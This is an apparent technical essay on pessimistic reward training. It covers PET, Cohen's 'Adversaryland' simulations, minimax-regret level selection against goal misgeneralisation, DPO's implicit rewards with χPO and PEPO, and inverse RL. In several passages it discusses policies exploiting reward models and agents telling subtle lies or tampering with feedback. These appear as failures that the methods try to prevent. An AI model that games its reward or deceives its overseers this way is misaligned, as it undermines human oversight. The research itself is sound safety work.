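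$\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the error in predicting the human comparisons, and $c$ is its weight. The policy $\pi_r$ generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one that $r$ scores highest. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly lowers the scores of these responses relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while the second term penalizes errors in predicting the comparisons. PET uses relative scores because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

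They tested PET on summarising online posts, with models of about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning the reward model, they trained new policies on it using PPO, with and without the KL penalty. Another language model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
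| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training with the ordinary reward model led to terrible summaries, while training with the pessimistic one did not. But the best PET policy was barely better than ordinary training with the penalty, so this is mainly evidence that a pessimistic reward can replace the penalty. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 compared with 95.0 for the best alternative.

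The PET policy also moved much further from the reference than the two policies trained with a KL penalty, so a large KL divergence alone does not show that a policy has exploited the reward model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), however, reward models hardened against adversarial text led to policies that stayed closer to the reference and that a language-model judge preferred.

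Xu, Kang and colleagues prove that PET's policy does nearly as well as any policy of the same kind that the data cover, with a shortfall that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. It applies to $\pi_r$, which uses the reward model for every answer. It doesn't cover the PPO policies in the table, which run without the reward model, so the evidence for them is only experimental.

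Those experiments measured how well the policies summarise posts like the ones in training, so they provide little evidence about what the policies would pursue elsewhere. In the coin game, a pessimistic reward could change the policy's goal only if the adversary could choose a reward for the coin and the policy trained on levels where the coin had moved. Armstrong and colleagues met both conditions. Their algorithm supplied the hypothesis that the reward was for the coin, and the agent using that hypothesis trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps with its own estimate of the reward. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, this agent went back for the coin.

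### Practising in a pessimistic simulation

Cohen's post *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes letting the policy meet new possibilities in simulation. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system will not cause some particular harm.) The agent acts in the world and collects data. An adversary then learns a world-model that must predict the recorded observations and rewards nearly as well as the best model available, but otherwise gives the agent as little reward as it can. The agent trains inside this world-model, which Cohen calls "Adversaryland":

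$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \,:\, L(\nu) \,\leq\, L_{\min} + \xi} V_\nu^\pi$$

$L(\nu)$ is the prediction loss of world-model $\nu$, possibly with a complexity penalty, and $\xi$ is the adversary's leeway. This is similar to Cohen and Hutter's agent, but trainable, and $\xi$ sets how pessimistic it is.

A related method already works for uncertain dynamics. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, alternate between improving a policy and adjusting a model of the environment to lower that policy's value. Averaged over the recorded data, the adjusted model's transitions must stay within a fixed distance of the best-fitting model's (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The theory guarantees a lower bound on the policy's true value, and the method outperformed earlier ones on standard benchmarks. Cohen's adversary must be able to vary how the world-model assigns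 reward, as well as its dynamics.

Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose every lie in the data received the minimum reward. One world-model predicts punishment for lies that people can recognise, and another predicts punishment for all lies. Both fit the data, and the adversary can choose the second because it gives less reward to an agent that lies subtly. The agent can then try subtle lies in the simulation and get punished for them. As with the detour to the coin, this works even if the first model is more probable. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

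He concludes that "Novel actions are in-distribution" and that this changes the problem of goal misgeneralisation. The claim is right about actions the policy tries in the simulation. But policy-gradient training samples actions from the policy itself, so a lie the policy never produces is never punished. Whether the policy would tell that lie later depends on whether it learned to avoid lying in general or only the kinds of lie it tried. The simulation can supply many more examples, but the network still has to generalise from them.

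Novel situations are harder because they can arise without the agent doing anything unusual. In the new level, the coin has moved before the agent takes a step. A world-model that matches the recordings starts nearly every level with the coin against the wall. In those levels, the two reward hypotheses assign the same reward, and the policy gets no practice seeking a coin elsewhere.

The adversary can use some of its leeway to move the coin. Suppose there are 10,000 recorded levels and the world-model moves the coin in 0.1% of its simulated ones. Each recorded level becomes 0.1% less probable, which adds about 10 to the total loss (measured as the negative logarithm of the probability). If the leeway is at least 10, the policy will train on some levels with moved coins, but only one in a thousand. Removing the coin from the same share of levels would add as much to the loss and would leave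 every policy without reward in those levels. Minimizing reward therefore doesn't particularly favor the levels that would teach the policy to seek the coin.

### What the adversary has to be able to represent

For the argument about lying to work, the adversary's model class must contain a world-model in which anything the designers would consider a lie is punished, even if it fools people. Such a model needs enough information about the world to identify convincing statements that are false. It must also fit the data, which depends on the labels. If the model assigns a 1% probability to a lie earning reward, each lie that fooled the labellers and earned reward adds about 4.6 to its loss, and a hundred of them add 460. The adversary can't use the model unless the leeway is large enough to allow that added loss.

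More leeway also lets in sillier hypotheses, such as Cohen's example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Enough of these would stop the agent from acting, and Cohen again relies on a mentor to prevent that. He also suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, and neutral about everything else. He would regard an agent that is too cautious to be useful as a graceful failure.

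In another version, the explicit hypotheses remain after training, and the system takes the worst case among them each time it runs. Cohen considers a system that must report whether a diamond is still in a vault, although a clever thief could fool the cameras. Some reporters that fit the training labels may track the diamond, while others may predict what a person watching the video would think. He proposes training several reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one of them tracks the diamond.

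### When the policy only comes close

A policy network will at best approximate the solution to a max-min problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, training stops within 0.01 of the best achievable value, and one in 200 simulated episodes offers a chance to gain from a subtle lie. An otherwise optimal policy that lies every time and gets nothing in those episodes loses at most 0.005, so it counts as near-optimal even though it lies whenever lying looks useful.

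Training a fresh policy on a finished pessimistic reward can go wrong even if the optimisation is perfect. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but we don't know which is which. If the adversary can blend the two hypotheses, its best choice is a reward of 0.5 for each action. Every policy then scores 0.5, including one that always takes the first action and would get nothing if the second were the right one. The policy with the best worst case chooses each action half the time, but the finished reward scores it no higher than any other. To learn that policy, the network has to train against an adversary that keeps adjusting the reward in response to its choices.

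Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem about the first of these problems. They keep the true reward fixed and consider which levels the policy trains on. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that perfectly pursues a proxy goal, such as running to the wall, loses more than an amount $C$ of the true return there. Suppose all other levels reward the two goals alike, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $q$ their share in deployment. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $qC$ of the true return there.

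The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the network's inductive biases. In the coin game with 1% of coins moved, ignoring discounting, a coin-seeker averages 1 and a wall-seeker that misses all the moved coins averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce either policy.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

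Their remedy is to train on whichever levels the current policy handles worst compared with the best policy for that level. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and a minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. The adversary can now play nothing but levels with moved coins, where the wall-seeker's regret is 1 instead of 0.01.

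The second theorem guarantees that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum has expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on *every* distribution over the levels available to the adversary. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could play each one perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most $\varepsilon$.

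If the policy can't tell which level it is in, no policy may be able to do well in all of them. The guarantee then weakens, because once the policy has matched the unavoidable regret in the hardest levels, training gives it no incentive to improve in easier ones. The theorem also assumes that the adversary's levels include those the policy will meet in deployment. Its most important assumption is that the designer can reward the true goal correctly in the distinguishing levels. Unlike Cohen's adversary, which addresses uncertainty about the reward, this one addresses uncertainty about which levels the policy might face, when the designer already knows the reward.

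Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained policies against adversaries that minimised return instead of maximising regret. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, walls blocked the way to the cheese in about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored, for most of the training mixes. The policies received almost no reward to learn from and did badly even in ordinary levels. Maximising regret avoids this problem because a level that nobody can solve has zero regret. PET's comparison with a reference policy serves a similar purpose, since the adversary gains nothing by lowering all scores equally.

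### How close did the methods get?

The main experiments used three small grid worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random and maximises average return, needed a fairly large share:

| Grid world | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
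|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies remained competent but pursued the proxy. In the dish maze, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust, so a small bias in the input can strongly influence the goal.

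They compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, so it can make more levels like a rare useful one. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not achieve the robustness that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million.

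Both methods must estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. The practical estimate is the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the current policy's average return. If the policy has always missed the cheese in a level, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero, just as it would be in an unsolvable level. An adversary using this estimate can therefore overlook the levels where the policy most consistently fails to pursue the true goal.

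This probably explains the worst result, in the keys-and-chests world. Chests are rare in its distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its edits let it follow the misleading estimates further. When a graph algorithm supplied the true best return, ACCEL generalised well in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Nobody has such an algorithm for most real tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for this kind of training, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports better results from averaging the estimate over an episode instead of taking it only at the start.

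With no distinguishing levels in the training mix, the standard version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits could change walls and starting positions but couldn't move the cheese away from the corner. A version that could put the cheese anywhere succeeded, so someone had to let the adversary vary the cheese's position. Even some of the better policies failed to find the cheese when it was in particular places.

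### After the reward model is gone

A bound on regret describes the policy's behaviour, so it still holds when the policy runs alone, whereas the $2\varepsilon$ bound needs an agent that chooses by its estimates. But applying the regret bound requires knowing $\varepsilon$ for the network that training actually produced. The worst level the adversary found gives only a lower bound on the largest regret, because regret could be higher in levels it missed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall, but in practice that shortfall is unknown.

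Random testing doesn't provide the ceiling either. If a policy gets the coin in all 10,000 randomly chosen levels, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.03% of such levels. But it could still fail completely in some rare type of level, and a change in the environment could make that type common.

A policy can have zero regret in every available level without having the intended goal. If the coin is the only yellow object in all of those levels, a policy that seeks coins and one that seeks yellow things earn the same return, and the adversary can't choose a level that separates them. The bound limits how much reward either policy can lose within those levels but doesn't apply in a world that also contains yellow gems.

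The true reward is also unavailable for language models. An adversary could search for prompts on which the policy does badly, but it would need a reward model or a human judge to score the policy's responses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding rare, revealing situations, which is plausible and would help with the search. But they acknowledge that reward functions are often wrong in such situations. In those cases, a better search would train the policy harder on the wrong reward.

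## What does pessimism mean when the reward is implied by the policy's own probabilities?

Developers can also train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, in which case PET and similar methods have nothing to make pessimistic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular way to do this, called DPO. It starts from the same objective as RLHF but derives the reward from the policy.

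### From the policy back to the reward

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward function $r$, consider the policy

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

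$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

If we put this expression into the RLHF objective, then for each prompt the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$.

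Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But the usual model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only differences in reward. It assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. DPO can therefore adjust the policy directly to minimise

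$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is about 0.07 when training doubles the response's probability and about −0.07 when training halves it.

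DPO falls between a planner and a policy with no reward estimate. The developers train no reward model, and the finished model answers without computing a reward, but anyone with both the policy and the reference policy can calculate a reward for any response.

This reward leaves out the term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a term predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. The omission is therefore harmless with a single reward function, but it can change which response has the best worst case over several. Suppose one hypothesis gives responses A and B rewards of 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.6. Adding 1 to both rewards in the first hypothesis changes none of its predicted preferences, but the second hypothesis now gives the lower reward for both responses, so a pessimist picks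 B. Adding 1 to the second hypothesis instead makes the pessimist pick A. A pessimistic version of DPO that compares several implicit rewards has to put them on a common baseline first.

### Why plain DPO is not pessimistic

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two responses. The first response has a slightly higher estimated reward, but that estimate is much less certain. The second response is the more sensible choice, but RLHF and DPO both favour the first because they treat the estimates as exact.

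Suppose two responses have estimated rewards of 0.55 and 0.50, with error margins of 0.40 and 0.05. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50% and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives the first, more uncertain response 62%. A policy trained the same way on the lower bounds, 0.15 and 0.45, would give it 5%.

DPO doesn't include those margins. Suppose the policy can set each response's probability separately, and one response beats another in three of four comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. This difference is the same if the response wins 300 of 400 comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 59,000 in both cases. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

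Something similar seems to happen in practice. When Barla and colleagues trained several language models with DPO, the models improved for the first few passes through the data and then got markedly worse. Stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't give the best version.

### Adding a linear term

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO. Let $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio by which training has changed a response's probability. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with

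$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one response has a reward 0.3 higher than another, which stays at its reference probability. Under DPO, the first response's probability ratio $z$ satisfies $\log z = 3$, so it rises to about 20. Under χPO, it satisfies $z + \log z = 4$, because the other response already has $\phi(1) = 1$, so it rises to about 2.9.

| Reward relative to the unchanged response | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under χPO |
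|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 22,000 | 8.8 |

The ratio grows exponentially with reward under DPO but roughly linearly under χPO, so an overestimated reward does less damage.

The linear term comes from adding a second penalty, based on the χ² divergence, to the KL penalty. This divergence limits how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. Let $e$ be the error in the estimated reward and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square size on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

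$$\mathbb{E}_\pi |e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \leq \varepsilon \sqrt{C^\pi}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

$C^\pi$ measures how well the reference policy's responses cover those of the new policy $\pi$, and the χ² penalty keeps it small. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C^\pi = 9$, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most 0.3.

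With a fixed $\beta$, the χ² penalty doesn't shrink as evidence about a response accumulates, and the penalty in conservative Q-learning has the same weakness. In the theory, $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, but this is only a partial fix because it weakens the penalty on all responses together, even those that nobody has compared.

### What the data must cover

Huang and colleagues show the difference with four responses to one prompt. The first is a safe response with a reward of 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two others are rare, with a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. One of these has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The learner considers two hypotheses, which differ only in which rare response has the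 reward of 1. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, as the coin and the wall did, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

With $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO policy based on the wrong hypothesis assigns 60% probability to the worthless rare response. The probability of the safe response, the best one in the data, falls from 50% to 40%. This policy's expected reward is 0.30 lower than if it always gave the safe response. χPO fits the same wrong reward but assigns only 3% to the worthless response, and its shortfall is 0.03. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 reduces DPO's shortfall to about 0.08, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of $\beta$.

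Their theorem compares χPO's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true expected reward is at most on the order of

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. The important quantity is $C^{\pi^*}$. For χPO to match a policy, the data need to cover only that policy's responses, whereas DPO's guarantees depend on the largest $C^\pi$ over all the policies it might choose. In the example, $C^\pi$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the safe response and 200 for one that always gives either rare response.

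The theorem also assumes that the responses in the data came from the reference policy, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement for clean labels. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a few corrupted labels can have a large effect. *Square χPO* replaces it with a squared error that can't exceed 1, and its guarantee still depends on a single policy's coverage. If labels flip at random, the shortfall still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

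### Measuring uncertainty instead

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) try to give DPO the estimates of reward uncertainty it lacks in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*. They use a separate ensemble of reward models to estimate the uncertainty $u$ for each response, and subtract it from the reward in the RLHF objective. Deriving DPO from this objective adds $u(y_w) - u(y_l)$ to the difference between implicit rewards in the loss. The policy then moves less towards a preferred response $y_w$ if its reward is uncertain, and further away from a rejected response $y_l$ if its reward is uncertain. If both are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

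They also tried multiplying the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$ to avoid this cancellation, where $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty. This doesn't give a true lower bound, because it raises negative rewards. For example, a factor of one half changes a reward of −0.8 to −0.4. Preferences also don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Finally, the $Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel, so the method has to assume that $Z(x)$ is close to 1.

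In tests on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, the multiplicative penalty did best, with an average score of 0.099 on 500 prompts, compared with −0.001 for DPO and 0.306 for the preferred responses in the dataset. But the scores came from the same five reward models that had supplied the uncertainties, and those models scored the human-preferred response higher only 67% of the time. On a prompt about which herbs could cure cancer, the ensemble gave 0.65 to an answer that warned against trying and 3.13 to a garbled list of remedies that included barbiturates and a lampshade. Its uncertainty was about the same for both answers, so a penalty would hardly have distinguished between them.

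Houliston and colleagues also sketch a version with no reward model, which they did not test. It would measure uncertainty in the implicit reward itself:

$$u(y \mid x) = \text{Uncertainty}\!\left\{ \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right\}.$$

One suggestion is to estimate uncertainty about the implicit reward from how varied the policy's answers to a prompt are. Variety seems a poor measure of this uncertainty, because a request to name any city has many good answers, and there is little doubt about their quality. Another suggestion is to train the policy using Bayesian methods, which would give a distribution over policies and therefore over implicit rewards.

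Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, gets several implicit rewards more simply. It splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. The training loss also shrinks implied reward differences that are based on few comparisons. In the version they analyse, this amounts to counting two extra losses against a response. Three wins out of four become three out of six, which implies no difference in reward, but 300 out of 400 become 300 out of 402, which is almost the same proportion.

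PEPO then takes the lowest implicit reward that any of the policies gives each response, after shifting each policy's rewards to a common baseline. The best policy for this worst-case reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi^\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is the baseline correction for policy $\ell$. Suppose the corrections are zero and two policies give responses A, B and C these probabilities:

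| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| PEPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

PEPO favours B, which neither policy ranked first, because it is the only response with a substantial probability under both. To sample from this distribution, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. Here it needs two draws on average. Sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest the system could answer "I do not know" if it runs out of attempts.

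Like χPO, PEPO needs data that cover only the policy it has to match, but it can be used without knowing how the responses were generated. This matters because developers often train small models on responses written by larger ones. But the proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. For a language model, that number is so large that the bound isn't useful. The proof also requires 27 policies for a single prompt with ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments.

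Those experiments used a dataset that includes responses from GPT-4, so χPO's guarantee didn't apply. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76% of comparisons against the model before training, and χPO won 71%. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87% and 83%. PEPO's results come from a faster version that takes the minimum at each word fragment and only approximates the policy in the theorem.

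PEPO also can't produce a single trained network. The system has to keep all its policies and compare their probabilities whenever it answers, and it loses its pessimism if the ensemble is discarded.

### A poor judge of new responses

An implicit reward is useful for pessimism only if it ranks unfamiliar responses sensibly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss.

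An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them, which counts against one possible explanation for the weakness of these models, that they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit one (98.0%), but when the implicit model was used to generate routes, none were correct. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so raising the probability of correct routes from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion gives them a high reward, even though the model will still almost never produce one.

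The implicit reward models did badly when the wording changed. In one experiment, the models learned to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong response.

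Razin and colleagues trace this to the way language models assign probabilities. At each position in a response, the probabilities of all possible tokens (words or word fragments) must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place. An explicit reward model has no such constraint, and its internal representations of two paraphrases are usually similar.

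They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat or on mathematics:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar responses | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded solutions | 99% | 52% |
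| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The third row is an exception, because implicit models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Implicit rewards depend heavily on wording, but they are not worse in every new situation.

The 2% figure is an average over four language models with three training runs each, and the results varied little. Because nearly all twelve implicit rewards had the same error, an ensemble that took the worst case over them would also have ranked most of the paraphrases backwards.

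### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

Part of Huang and colleagues' proof shows that if a policy gives every response some probability, it is the only policy that maximises its own implicit reward minus the matching penalty. This is true even of a model fine-tuned on random text, so it isn't evidence that the policy pursues a goal.

The size of the implicit reward also depends on the formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training makes one response 20 times as probable and leaves another unchanged, their rewards differ by 0.3 under DPO's formula and by 2.2 under χPO's. A policy identical to its reference has an implicit reward of zero for everything, however strongly both favour some outcome.

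Suppose that in one frame of the coin game, the reference policy moves right half the time and the trained policy does so 97% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.07 for moving right and −0.28 for anything else. A coin-seeker and a wall-seeker with the same probabilities in every training frame have the same implicit reward in those frames. Their rewards differ once the coin moves, but to compute them we need each policy's probabilities in the new level, and from those we can already predict what it will do.

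The implicit reward therefore restates the policy's probabilities relative to a reference, and none of this work shows that the policy pursues it as a goal in new situations. To predict behaviour in a new level, we would need a reward function fixed in advance. Methods that infer rewards from a trained policy's behaviour try to find one.

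## Can a policy's implicit reward be recovered from its behaviour?

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator is often a person, but it can also be a trained network, which is convenient to study because anyone who has it can run it in any situation and read off its exact action probabilities. Those probabilities don't determine a single reward function, and the ambiguity matters most when the environment changes. If they did determine one, we could predict what the network would do in a new environment and reason about the worst case.

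### What behaviour determines

The standard model assumes a soft-optimal agent, which usually takes the best action and takes worse ones less often. Formally, it maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices. Its policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

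Economists use the same formulas but assume that the agent always picks the best option, and that part of each option's appeal is random and hidden from the observer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict the same behaviour.

Taking logarithms of the first formula gives $\log \pi = Q - V$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

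An observer who knows only the policy can't calculate $V$, because $V$ depends on the unknown reward. In fact, any function of the state will do in its place. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')].$$

Every choice of $\nu$ gives a reward function for which $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. No other reward functions fit, a result that Kang traces to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

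Setting $\nu = 0$ shows that $\log \pi$ is always a valid answer. An agent that receives $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as its reward will behave exactly as $\pi$ does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that imitating the behaviour therefore already solves the problem, unless something else constrains the reward. This solution exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, as with implicit rewards, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the policy has a goal.

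The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Along any run, almost all of the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big[\nu(s_t) - \gamma\, \nu(s_{t+1})\big] = \nu(s_0).$$

Using $\log \pi$ as the reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, but they warn that it holds only for the discount factor and the transitions under which the agent was acting.

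### Two doors

A level with two doors shows what happens when the transitions change. The agent picks a door, and the level ends in the room behind it. In training, the right door leads to a room with a coin and the left door to an empty room. The trained policy goes right 90% of the time.

Let going left and being in the empty room both have zero reward, and ignore discounting. For the agent to go right nine times as often as left, the total return from going right must be $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The observed behaviour doesn't show how to divide this between the movement and the room. If the coin room has reward $k$, the movement has reward $2.2 - k$, and every value of $k$ fits. (In the formula, $k$ is the value of $\nu$ in the coin room.)

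Now swap the doors, and let the agent know about it:

| $k$ | Reward for going right | Reward for the coin room | Goes right in training | Goes right after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | −97.8 | 100 | 90% | almost never |

Consider a pessimist who takes the worst case over all these rewards. In the original level, going right returns 2.2 and going left returns 0 whatever $k$ is, so pessimism makes no difference. After the swap, going right returns $2.2 - k$ and going left returns $k$. Since $k$ can be any number, either action could be arbitrarily bad. An agent that goes right with probability $p$ has an expected return of

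$$2.2p + (1 - 2p)k,$$

and only $p = 1/2$ makes $k$ disappear. The pessimist therefore tosses a coin, which guarantees 1.1. It would do this whether the trained policy liked coins or liked going right, so it has learned nothing useful from watching.

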